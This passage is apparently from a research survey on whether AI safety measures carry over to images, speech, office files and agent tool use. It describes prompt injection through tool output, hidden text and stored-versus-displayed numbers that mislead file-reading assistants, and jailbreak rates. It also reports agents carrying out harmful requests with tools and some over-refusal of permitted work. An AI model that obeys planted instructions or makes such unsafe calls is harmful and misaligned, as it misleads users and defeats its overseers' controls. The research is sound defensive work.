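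The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using a guard model's activations on ordinary text, then applied it to the model's activations on altered text. For one kind of alteration, the classifier detected harm in about 8 in 100 harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 missed, and about 7 in 100 that WildGuard missed. The first estimates were higher, at 17 and 23 in 100, because the classifier was partly recognising requests from its training data. They fell when it was tested on new requests.

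More training on verdicts may help a guard whose activations already contain the harmful meaning, but it cannot help one that never extracts that meaning. Zhang, Feng and colleagues could not determine which failure occurs with true ciphers, where each guard blocked at most 2 in 100 harmful requests. They also have not shown that the guards' verdicts depend on the information the classifier found. To test this, they propose removing that information from the activations and checking whether the verdicts change.

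## Experiments on images, audio and office documents

A language model cannot use a photograph, a voice message or a spreadsheet until other software has converted it. Each conversion can change or lose part of the content. A guard model and the main model may receive different versions of the same input, so parser differentials can arise here too.

### How pictures, sound and files reach a model

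Developers commonly use one or more of these conversions:

- An encoder is a neural network that turns a picture or recording into lists of numbers like those the model uses for words, so that the model can process them together.
- Transcription turns speech into text. It keeps the words but loses the speaker's tone and any background noise.
- Text extraction takes the text out of a file, such as a Word document, and usually discards much of the layout.

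One company may process documents in several ways. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, a guide for programmers, a model with vision receives both the text and an image of each page of a PDF, but only the text of a Word or PowerPoint file, without its pictures and charts. For a spreadsheet, the software passes on at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, plus a summary written by a model. The processing can also depend on where the user puts the file. OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that a PDF in a user's message reaches the model as text and images, while a PDF among a project's files reaches it only as text. On other ChatGPT plans, the software discards all images in documents, according to OpenAI's *File uploads FAQ*.

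If the shop's homework check reads only typed text, it misses an equation in a customer's photo, but the main model still receives the equation through its encoder. The main model's refusal training is then the only protection left, so it matters whether that training also works on inputs other than text.

### The same requests as text, image and speech

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same 200 harmful requests in every medium each model accepts. The requests came from two public test sets. Software made an image of each request's text, and a speech synthesiser read the text aloud. GPT-5.2, which was not one of the six models, judged the answers and counted a refusal whenever a model declined or avoided helping.

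| Refusal rate | Text | Image | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 96% | not accepted |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 71% | not accepted |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97% | 97% | 95% |

Except for GPT-4o with images, every model's refusal rates for images and speech were within four percentage points of its rate for text. Four of the models also accept video, and Qwen2.5-Omni had the largest gap there, at seven points. GPT-4o's 71% refusal rate for images understates how well it resisted the requests, because the rate leaves out empty replies. None of its valid answers to the images fully complied with the request.

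These results are reassuring only for simple cases. The images showed nothing but the written request, and developers may have trained their models on such well-known requests. The comparison also included no harmless requests, and some models also refuse those more often when they arrive as images. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found that most of the models it tested refused fewer than 5% of safe queries in plain text, but 10% to 60% when the input included an image of written text.

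Other studies found that safeguards weakened much more with images. In *MMAligner* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini refused the same unsafe inputs 26 percentage points less often when they included images, and Gemini 3 Flash refused them 22 points less often. Gemini 3 Flash had refused slightly more often with images in the test by Wang, Lin and colleagues, so the choice of requests and pictures probably matters as much as the model. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that attacks on three open models succeeded 11.6 points more often on average when the instruction was sent as an image containing only its text than when it was sent as plain text.

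A written safety reminder does not close this gap. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) gave such a reminder to three open models that reason before answering. With the reminder, attacks on one model, LLaVA-CoT, succeeded 0% of the time when the harmful instruction was in text and 51.5% of the time when it was in an image. Attacks on the other two models also succeeded more often with images, by 13.9 and 19.0 percentage points.

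### What a transcript leaves out

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared typed and spoken requests in English and Chinese, and likewise found that refusals of plainly harmful requests mostly carried over to speech. Gemini 3 Pro refused spoken requests even more often, rejecting 92.1% of those in clear recordings compared with 82.5% of those in English text.

Gemini 3 Pro protected account numbers, access keys and similar secrets less well in speech than in text. When asked to repeat, format or save such a secret, it disclosed it in 23.9% of typed cases and 77.7% of spoken ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 68.5% and 89.8%. The open models disclosed secrets in most cases in both media, but slightly less often in speech. When asked directly, Gemini 3 Flash recognised the sensitive content in 98.0% of the clear English recordings, yet it disclosed the secret in 88.8%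 of them, so failure to notice the secret does not explain its result.

In other tests, the words were harmless and only the sound revealed a risk. For example, a child's voice asked how to use a power drill. A good answer would account for the child's age and suggest finding an adult. GPT-4o-Audio answered every request in a child's voice as though an adult had asked. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, took the voice into account 49.3% of the time, even though all the models had received a general reminder that the sound might matter. When a written note said the speaker was a child, the best of three text models responded appropriately 92.5% of the time.

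The recordings were clear enough that people identified the child's voice in 98.5% of the clips they checked. A guard that reads only a transcript cannot catch such cases, because the transcript contains only an ordinary question about a drill.

### Guards trained on some media and tested on others

A guard can avoid this problem by taking in pictures and sound directly, but it may then need harmful examples from every medium. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, tested how well a guard works on a medium missing from its training. Their guard, OmniGuard, is adapted from Qwen2.5-Omni, which already accepts text, images, video and audio. The full training set has more than 210,000 examples, each with a label and a larger model's explanation of that label. Training on the explanations as well as the labels raised scores by one to two points in each medium.

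The scores are again F1 scores, calculated from recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A guard with 90% recall and 60% precision has an F1 score of 72 out of 100. This is below the ordinary average of 75 because F1 gives more weight to the lower of the two numbers.

For the test of carry-over, Zhu and colleagues trained versions of OmniGuard on three media at a time and left out the fourth.

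| F1 score | Medium included in training | Medium left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Image | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Published average | 81.8 | 79.4 |

The published averages match the table only if audio is left out. With audio, they are 77.5 and 75.8. The text scores also look doubtful. In the paper's main test, the full guard had an F1 of 77.2 and an accuracy of 88.0% on text, so the paper may have swapped the F1 and accuracy columns in this row. Swapping them back would make the text scores 80.1 and 77.4. On any of these readings, leaving a medium out lowers scores by only about two or three points.

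Audio was the weakest medium whether or not the training included it. Its score was slightly higher without audio training, and Zhu and colleagues attribute this to leaving text out of the training. The version trained without text did worse on an audio test made up of text prompts read aloud, so text training seems to help a guard judge speech.

The small losses are better explained by a shared mechanism than by mismatched generalization, at least in guards. Qwen2.5-Omni could already process all four media, so the losses do not show that a guard can judge a medium new to its underlying model.

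An outside test had less favourable results. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as guards, including OmniGuard and a later guard from *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026).

| Unsafe recall | OmniGuard 7B | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | Mean of all models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Audio | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| Image | 93% | 97% | 89% |
| Video | 26% | 8% | 42% |
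| Text with image | 44% | 98% | 83% |
| Text with video | 53% | 73% | 76% |

Video was the weakest medium here, although both guards had trained on videos. Unfamiliar material seems to be the cause. The test videos came from *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which converts 972 original items into 24 versions each, while on another collection, SafeWatch, OmniGuard had an F1 of 85. A guard can therefore apply its training to a new medium and still fail on a new collection in a medium it was trained on.

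High recall on video can be misleading too. The guard MultiGuard caught 98% of the harmful videos, but it also flagged 55% of the blank videos that Wang, Chen and colleagues substituted for the originals.

Some content is harmful only when media are combined. Zhu and colleagues give the example of the words "I want to fly" with a picture of a person on a rooftop. The 15 models caught an average of 39% of pairs in which a harmless text and a harmless image are unsafe together, and OmniGuard 7B caught 8%. If a developer ran one guard on the text and another on the picture, neither guard would have anything to flag.

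### Office documents that people and models read differently

In these experiments, the models received the content that the testers meant to send, but with office documents they may not. A person reads what Word, Excel or PowerPoint displays, while a model usually reads the output of an extractor. The files are ZIP archives, like Android apps, and they store text, formatting and layout in separate parts. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, studied how the two readings differ and treats the difference as a parser differential in which the second reader is a language model.

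One example is a budget whose total is stored as 1,000,000 in a cell formatted to show amounts in thousands, so a person who opens it in Excel sees $1,000. Most extractors ignore the format and give the model 1,000,000. If a manager opens the file and approves the budget, and an agent then makes the payment from its own reading, the agent could pay $1,000,000 when the approval should have limited it to $1,000.

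Li examined ten widely used open-source extractors. An analysis of program code showed which parts of a file the underlying libraries could read. Li then put a unique marker in each chosen location, ran the extractors and searched their output for the markers. The results revealed two kinds of error:

- In 19 locations, at least one extractor read text that people cannot see in the normal view. Examples include speaker notes, hidden rows and the descriptions attached to pictures. Ten of these locations were in PowerPoint files.
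- In 12 locations, at least one extractor dropped text that people can see, such as headers, footers and footnotes. Eight were in Word files.

Every extractor made at least one such error. Extractors also changed how visible content appeared. Six of the seven that read spreadsheets passed on the stored number instead of the displayed one, and four of the five that read presentations put text boxes in a different order than a person would read them.

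The features behind these errors are common in ordinary files, so a model can misread a document that nobody has tampered with. In a sample of 2,229 real documents, 7% of spreadsheets displayed a number materially different from the stored one, 56% of Word documents had footers, and 71% of presentations had speaker notes.

### Eight products and five misleading files

To measure the effect on finished products, Li built files for five scenarios and gave them to four chat assistants and four coding agents in October 2026. Li tested each product ten times per scenario. An attack counted as successful if the answer adopted the misleading reading without mentioning any discrepancy.

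| Misleading answers in ten trials | Share of all trials | Stored number used | Hidden text read | Hidden text changes a word | Visible text dropped | Slide text reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 86% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Codex | 82% | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Claude | 80% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 80% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
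| ChatGPT | 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Code | 24% | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 22% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

For each of the eight products, at least one file misled the product in all ten trials, and 64% of all 400 trials succeeded. The number format was the most effective, misleading seven products in at least nine of ten trials. Dropped text can be just as serious. In that scenario, a pump manual gave its maximum safe pressure in the footer, so a summary made without the footer left out the limit.

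Products from the same company differed widely. Claude gave misleading answers in 80% of trials and Claude Code in 24%, while Google's Gemini did so in 100% and its coding agent Antigravity in 22%. The wording of the tasks could explain part of the difference, since Li asked the chat assistants only for a summary but gave the coding agents a specific task for each document. The coding agents also handled the files differently, according to their records. Copilot CLI and Codex relied on standard extraction, while Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the archives and inspected the parts. When Antigravity checked the number format, it reported that the cell stored one value and displayed another.

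A controlled experiment confirms that extraction caused the errors. Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the text from one extractor, Microsoft's markitdown, with a neutral question about each document. The test covered four of the scenarios and left out the reordered slide. All three models gave the misleading answer in every trial, but they answered correctly every time when given text extracted from clean versions of the same documents. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual amounts, but the extractor had ignored the format of those too, so they added up to it.

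The choice of model can still matter if the model can examine the document in more than one way. In Notion, a document application that lets users choose between models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the misleading answer in every trial, while Grok 4.6 gave it in none. All three first read extracted text, but Grok also called a vision model to examine the displayed pages.

### Why a scanner for instructions finds nothing

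A prompt-injection scanner looks for text meant to direct the model, and a malware scanner looks for harmful code. The budget file contains neither. It is a valid spreadsheet with an ordinary number in it, and the only instruction the model follows is the user's request for a summary. More refusal training would not help either, because summarising a budget is harmless.

A guard model that reads the extractor's output has the same problem as the main model, because it receives a total of 1,000,000 with no sign that a person saw a different figure. Blocking every file with unusual formatting or hidden parts would not work, since most presentations have speaker notes and most Word documents have footers. A safeguard can detect the mismatch only by comparing what the model receives with what a person sees.

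### Prism

Li's defence, Prism, tries to give the model the version of a file that a person sees. The published standard for Office files specifies most of what Office programs display, including which text is hidden and how numbers appear. Prism's main component applies these rules directly to the file. It collects the text, removes what the normal view hides, converts stored values into displayed ones and puts the remaining text in order. For the budget, it outputs the displayed total. This takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document on average, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown.

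The standard leaves some details open, such as the position of a floating text box, which can depend on the program that displays it. For such cases, a second component displays the document in two different programs, has a vision model read the images and compares the readings. If the readings differ, Prism flags the passage as ambiguous. This check takes about 12 seconds per document. In the sample, about 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and 99% of presentations would need it, so Prism is fast mainly for spreadsheets and Word documents.

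Prism corrected all five scenarios. Li created 28 further documents that varied the wording, numbers and locations. The three models gave misleading answers in all 84 cases when they used text from ordinary extraction, and in none when they used Prism's text. Of 26 slide layouts, 14 had a single clear order, and the slower component found it in all 14. It also flagged one layout where the two programs disagreed.

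A developer can use Prism to replace an extractor or to check an extractor's output. Checking suits coding agents better, because they choose their own tools for reading files. When Li ran the check on 193 harmless documents, it flagged five (2.6%), several of which did contain text that a model and a person would read differently.

These results come from the defence's own designer, and the 28 extra documents used only the kinds of error that the fast component handles. Several cases remain open:

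- The fast component does not yet cover text in PowerPoint files, or chart text and print headers in spreadsheets.
- Text can count as visible under the standard and still be practically impossible for a person to read. Li found an example that the fast component missed, and has not tested the slower one on such text.
- The two display programs may share an error, in which case their agreement proves nothing.
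- Visible text might influence the vision model that reads the pages.
- When Prism only checks an extractor, it ignores changes in the order of whole lines to avoid false alarms, so it can miss a harmful reordering.

Prism also does not handle PDFs, web pages or older Office formats. Li expects the approach to extend to other formats whose specifications determine what a person sees. Photographs and recordings have no such specification, so a developer cannot use this method to work out what a model should have seen or heard in them.

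## Experiments on tool output and agents' records

When an agent opens a spreadsheet, web page, email or database record, its model receives the contents as tool output, so the agent may read much more text from strangers than from its own user. Agents also turn a model's text into actions, and refusal training based on chat may not prepare the model for that.

### The agent loop

An agent can be very simple. The ones that Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested are ordinary language models with a list of tools added to their context, which is all the text a model processes before it writes. The list gives each tool's name and the details it needs. An agent that takes several steps works in a loop:

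1. Ordinary software puts the developer's instructions, the list of tools and the user's request into the context.
2. The model writes either a reply or a call to a tool.
3. If it writes a call, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the context.
4. The model processes the longer context and writes its next call or reply.

A browser agent, for example, starts with a goal and a web page. At each step it reads the page's code, a screenshot or both, then picks an action, such as a click.

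Prompt injection through a tool is possible because the tool's result in step 3 enters the same context as the user's request, and nothing built in separates the two.

Agents can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can obey instructions planted in a tool's output, as when the shop's assistant cancels an order because of a note that someone other than the customer planted. They can also carry out a harmful request from the user. If a customer asks for another customer's home address, for example, the same model might refuse in a chat but look up the address when it has a tool for that.

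### Refusing in chat, complying with tools

A 2024 test of browser agents gave early evidence that safeguards are weaker in agents than in chat. For *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) collected 100 harmful tasks and built imitation websites for most of them. If a task began as a chat request, they changed it as little as possible, for instance by asking the agent to email a plan instead of just writing it. When asked directly, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. Some tasks consisted of individually harmless steps, such as clicking an advertisement over and over, so training on harmful text may not have covered them.

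Newer models still show the gap. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm, a public collection of harmful tasks for agents. They kept each request the same and changed only the instructions and tools around it.

| Share of harmful requests refused | Chat | Told to act as an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to use the tools |
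|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

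Refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points from chat to tool use. Instructions to act as an agent made little difference without tools. Refusals fell in every model once the tools were visible, even though the last instruction was to answer in words. Making the tools visible accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop. The prompt also contained an earlier instruction to call tools, and when Rodríguez and colleagues removed it, visible tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the drop.

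A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of its refusal rate with tools. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B both refused about 94% of the requests in chat, but with tools, one refused 10% and the other 78%.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a guard model judged the chat replies while a program checked for calls to harmful tools. Rodríguez and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning where they could, so reasoning models may behave differently. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) also tested the same model on the same harmful requests, and refusals fell from 58% to 3% when the model worked as an agent.

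Gupta and colleagues measured the gap using only requests that a model had refused in chat, so that its overall refusal rate would not affect the result. They counted how many of these requests led to an unsafe tool call in a matched version with tools. They used fixed rules to identify unsafe calls, such as those that lacked a required approval. Among five open models, the share ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B.

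Command R's figure is low because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, not because it showed good judgement. Every one of those calls was unsafe. Unlike the chat versions, the matched versions named specific tools, so the wording may have contributed to the gap.

Safety reminders in the developer's instructions helped some models much more than others. They cut the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. The problem affects frontier models as well as small open ones. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models and found 219 cases in which a model with such reminders refused in words but still attempted a forbidden call.

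### Recognising harm without refusing

One possible explanation is that models fail to recognise harm when a request comes with tools. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this by computing a harmfulness direction for each model from chat requests. That direction also separated harmful from harmless requests with tools fairly well (AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91), so most of the information about harm was still present.

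With tools, a request had to look more harmful before the model refused it, so models carried out requests with scores that would have led to a refusal in chat. The difference was largest among the requests that scored as least harmful. Aziz and colleagues had found a different problem with rare languages, in which harmful requests scored too low to reach the refusal threshold.

Gupta and colleagues tried to reverse the effect inside their five models. They found a refusal direction in each model, and activations along it were weaker in four of them when tools were present. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling tools altogether. The weaker signal is therefore only part of the explanation, and strengthening it is a crude fix that can also stop harmless work.

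As with rare languages, these results fit mismatched generalization, but they do not show which stage of training causes the gap. Refusal training may have contained few examples with tools, in which case adding more might close the gap. Training models to use tools eagerly could also have caused it.

### Ranking instructions by source

Developers try to prevent the other failure, obedience to tool output, by teaching models whose instructions take priority. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's ranking, called an instruction hierarchy, which puts the company that provides the model first, then the developer of the product, then the user, and tool output last. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one. If the shop's developer has banned homework help, the model should reply in French when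 a customer asks it to, but it should not solve an equation for them.

Taken literally, the rule would not cover a planted note with an instruction to add a sentence to the assistant's reply, because the addition contradicts nothing the customer asked for. Under a stricter rule, the assistant would treat tool output only as information and give no authority to any instructions in it.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. Each task contained a simple high-ranking rule, such as always including a certain word. Another model wrote a lower-ranking message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and revised it after seeing the results. Guo and colleagues used a short program to check whether the answer kept the rule, because a model acting as judge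 is easier to fool.

A model could earn rewards in such tasks by refusing everything that looks suspicious. The training therefore included tasks that only resembled conflicts, in which refusing counted as a failure. Training without these tasks lowered the average score on tests of needless refusal from 95% to 83%.

Training raised the share of answers that respected the ranking from 84.1% to 94.1%, averaged over 16 tests. The trained model resisted 100% of an internal set of prompt injections against agents, up from 44%, and 91% of a public set, up from 88%. It did slightly worse in ordinary use, where its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

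The perfect score came from a fixed set of attacks. Guo and colleagues also paid people to attack the models and revise their attempts as they went. These testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, despite making more attempts per task against the latter (an average of 52, compared with 33). A second check on the model's answers lowered their success rate to 7.1%. The testers worked on the same types of task as the training, not on tool output, so nobody has shown whether the model would keep its perfect injection score against an adaptive attack.

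### A controlled test of conflicting instructions

In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) compared how often models follow instructions in tool output with how often they follow users who contradict the developer. Their test has 2,323 scenarios with a conflict and 365 without one, and they ran each scenario five times on 32 model configurations.

In the tool scenarios, the user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of recent emails, and the tool returns text containing an instruction the user never gave. Some scenarios supply the tool's output in advance, so every model receives the same text. In others, the model works as a coding, shopping or health-support agent in a simulation and chooses its own tool calls. A model passes if it ignores the planted instruction.

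| Share of conflicts in which the higher-ranking instruction prevailed | User against developer | Tool output against user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The models succeeded in 98.3% of tool scenarios without a planted instruction, so the low scores do not come from an inability to do the tasks. Models that did well against users usually did well against tool output too, but Grok 4.20 was an exception, so developers cannot rely on this pattern.

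Averaged over all 32 configurations, models resisted instructions to use tools without permission 77.7% of the time, but resisted instructions about the reply's form, such as its language, only 49.8% of the time. Many failures would therefore do less damage than an unauthorised purchase. Still, models resisted instructions to misreport a source's contents only 45.4% of the time, and a false summary can mislead a user even if the model takes no forbidden action.

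Adding a detailed warning about prompt injection to the developer's instructions raised the average pass rate from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5%. A warning apparently helps only if the model has already learned to give the developer's instructions priority.

The planted instructions came from fixed templates, so even Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score does not show that it would resist an attacker who adapts. How often attacks succeed in finished products also depends on the safeguards around the model.

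### One safety case in five formats

When the main model fails to refuse, a guard model can still catch the harm if it can judge the record of what the agent did. Many guards were trained only on prompts and replies. With UniGuard, Pham and colleagues try to make a guard's judgement carry over to other formats by training it on the same case in several forms.

A customer's attempt to obtain somebody else's address could appear as:

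- a prompt, in which the customer asks for the address;
- a response, in which the assistant reveals it;
- a conversation that arrives at the address after several turns;
- an agent record, in which the assistant looks up the address and emails it;
- a multi-agent record, in which one agent drafts the email and another approves it despite a privacy warning.

Pham and colleagues had a model write conversations and agent records based on 1,000 cases from public safety datasets. This produced about 8,500 training examples, mostly agent records, with both safe and unsafe versions. They then trained the small guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B further on these examples to create UniGuard-0.6B.

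Part of the training simply teaches the guard to label each example safe or unsafe. Another part, called contrastive learning, brings different versions of a case together. The guard turns each version *i* into a list of numbers *z*ᵢ, and the product *z*ᵢ·*z*ⱼ measures how similar two versions are, with 1 as the maximum. If *p* is another version of the same case with the same label, the penalty for the pair is

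−log [exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*ₚ/*τ*) / Σₐ exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*ₐ/*τ*)],

where the sum runs over all the other examples in the batch and *τ* is a fixed number, here 0.07. The penalty is small when *p* is much more similar to *i* than the rest are.

UniGuard trained on batches of 32 examples, so each example was compared with its partner and 30 others. If an example's similarity is 0.9 with its partner and 0.5 with each of the others, the fraction is 0.91 and the penalty is about 0.1. If the partner's similarity is also 0.5, the fraction is 1/31 and the penalty is about 3.4. Training adjusts the guard to lower the penalty, which makes the two versions more similar to each other and less similar to other cases and to versions with the opposite label.

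Training clearly changed the guard's internal representations. Pham and colleagues took each example in a held-out set and found the most similar example in a different format. The two belonged to the same case 2.7% of the time before training and 39.5% afterwards.

### Results on three unfamiliar tests

Pham and colleagues then used three outside tests. ATBench contains agent records in an unfamiliar layout. PolicyGuardBench pairs records of web agents with written policies, and the guard must decide whether the agent broke the policy. DynaBench also supplies a policy, but the policy can differ between examples.

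| F1 score | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B (base guard) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| AgentDoG, built for agent records | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard, built for fixed policies | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard, built for changing policies | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| UniGuard-0.6B without contrastive learning | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 |

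UniGuard scored an average of 45.1 points higher than its base guard, and its scores on ordinary prompts and replies barely changed. The specialised guards did best on the kind of test they were built for and often did badly on others. PolicyGuard, for example, scored 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench and 7.1 on ATBench. Removing contrastive learning lowered UniGuard's average score by 20.5 points, and leaving agent records out of the training lowered its score more than leaving out any other format.

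These F1 scores look less impressive next to a guard that flags everything. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) labels 497 of its 1,000 records unsafe, so flagging all of them gives a precision of 49.7%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.4, exactly UniGuard's score. The F1 alone cannot show whether UniGuard does the same. The base guard's score of 9.8 means it caught at most about a tenth of the unsafe records, so part of the large gain may come from flagging more often rather than from telling safe and unsafe records apart.

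The same caution applies to AgentDoG. Li and colleagues found that it caught 88.9% of the unsafe records with a precision of 59.2%, which implies that it also flagged about 60% of the safe ones. GPT-5.4, the best model they tested, had an F1 of 76.7 and flagged about 40% of the safe records.

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42.4% of the cases in PolicyGuardBench are violations, so flagging every case would score about 59.5. AgentDoG and DynaGuard scored close to that, and UniGuard scored about five points above it.

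PolicyGuardBench also changes the guard's task from detecting harm to detecting policy violations. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, a shopping agent buys alcohol and more than one cake when the policy forbids both. Neither purchase is harmful in itself, so a guard trained to detect harm could process the record correctly and still label it safe. Adding policies to UniGuard's training raised its score on this test from 64.8 to 70.3 but hardly changed its scores on the other two. Low scores on PolicyGuardBench are therefore weaker evidence of problems with formats than low scores on ATBench. Even ATBench does not isolate the effect of format, because its records are also much longer than those in UniGuard's training set.

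### Confident mistakes and human review

A guard's confidence can also determine which cases people see. The system acts automatically on high-confidence verdicts and sends low-confidence cases to a person or a stronger model. A high-confidence mistake therefore does more damage than a low-confidence one, because nobody checks it. Too little confidence fills the review queue with cases the guard had already judged correctly.

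Expected calibration error measures how far a guard's confidence is from its accuracy. A tester groups verdicts by the guard's confidence, finds each group's gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a guard is 95% confident throughout but right only 60% of the time, its error is 35 percentage points. Every specialised guard that Pham and colleagues tested had an error above 30 points on at least one of the three outside tests.

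UniGuard's training compares the guard's confidence on one version of a case with the probability it gives to the correct label in the other versions. If the guard is 98% sure about an agent record but gives the correct label only 60% probability in the other versions, training lowers its confidence. Training penalizes overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence. Average calibration error fell from 43.4 for the base guard to 7.9. Thermometer, a standard method that adjusts confidence after training, reached about 10 on the same guard, so most of the improvement does not require the new penalty.

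Pham and colleagues also simulated a review queue. They used their own data to choose a confidence threshold meant to let the guard decide at least 80% of cases by itself, then applied that threshold to the outside tests.

| | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases decided automatically, with calibration training | 73.3% | 78.4% | 75.9% |
| Cases decided automatically, without it | 34.1% | 41.9% | 40.7% |
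| F1 on those cases, with calibration training | 75.0 | 67.2 | 82.3 |
| F1 on those cases, without it | 87.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |

On ATBench, calibration training would cut the review queue from 659 records in every 1,000 to 267. But F1 on the automatic decisions was lower, so the smaller queue may leave more mistakes unreviewed. A fairer comparison would send the same number of cases to review under both versions and count the mistakes that remain.

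Pham and colleagues do not claim that UniGuard will work with new tools or new kinds of harm. Its training records are synthetic and may be simpler than real ones, and three outside tests cover few of the layouts that agents use. The tests also leave out attackers who adapt to the guard. A guard that judges an agent's whole record also reads the tools' output, including anything an attacker has planted there, so the guard itself could be a target for prompt injection.

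## Developers' own measurements by product and setting

When a company releases a new AI model, it often publishes a system card, a document that describes what the model can do, how the company tested its safety and what weaknesses it found. Many academic experiments study a model on its own, but a system card can also cover finished products, with the company's own instructions and guard models in place, and can give separate results for a chat app, a coding agent and a browser. The company usually runs most of the tests itself, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

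### Harmful requests in chat and in agents

The card for Opus 5 shows how much difference between settings one overall score could hide. Anthropic gave its models harmful requests in four settings. The first was the API, which programmers use to connect their own software to a model, and Anthropic added no instructions of its own there. The second was the Claude app, where the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety rules. The other two were a coding agent and an agent that operates a computer.

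| Harmful requests handled safely | Chat, API | Chat, Claude app | Coding agent | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 97.5% | 98.8% | 89.4% | 81.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.1% | not available | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 99.2% | 92.4% | 84.7% |
| Opus 5 | 96.3% | 98.5% | 89.0% | 93.8% |

Opus 4.8 did best of the four models in API chat and worst in computer use, while Opus 5 did the reverse. A developer who used the chat scores to choose a model for a computer-use agent would have picked the worst of the four.

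The table cannot show how much of the gap comes from the setting itself, because each test used different requests. The chat test covers 16 subjects, the coding test has 61 prompts on topics such as malware, and the computer-use test has 112 tasks, some about surveillance. Anthropic also scored the chat test by harmless answers but the agent tests by refusals. Rodríguez and colleagues kept the requests the same, so their results are better evidence that tools themselves weaken refusals.

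A model that refuses more malicious requests can also complete fewer permitted ones. Sonnet 5 refused the largest share of malicious coding requests but completed only 91.6% of the permitted ones, compared with 99.8% for Opus 5.

### The system prompt and longer conversations

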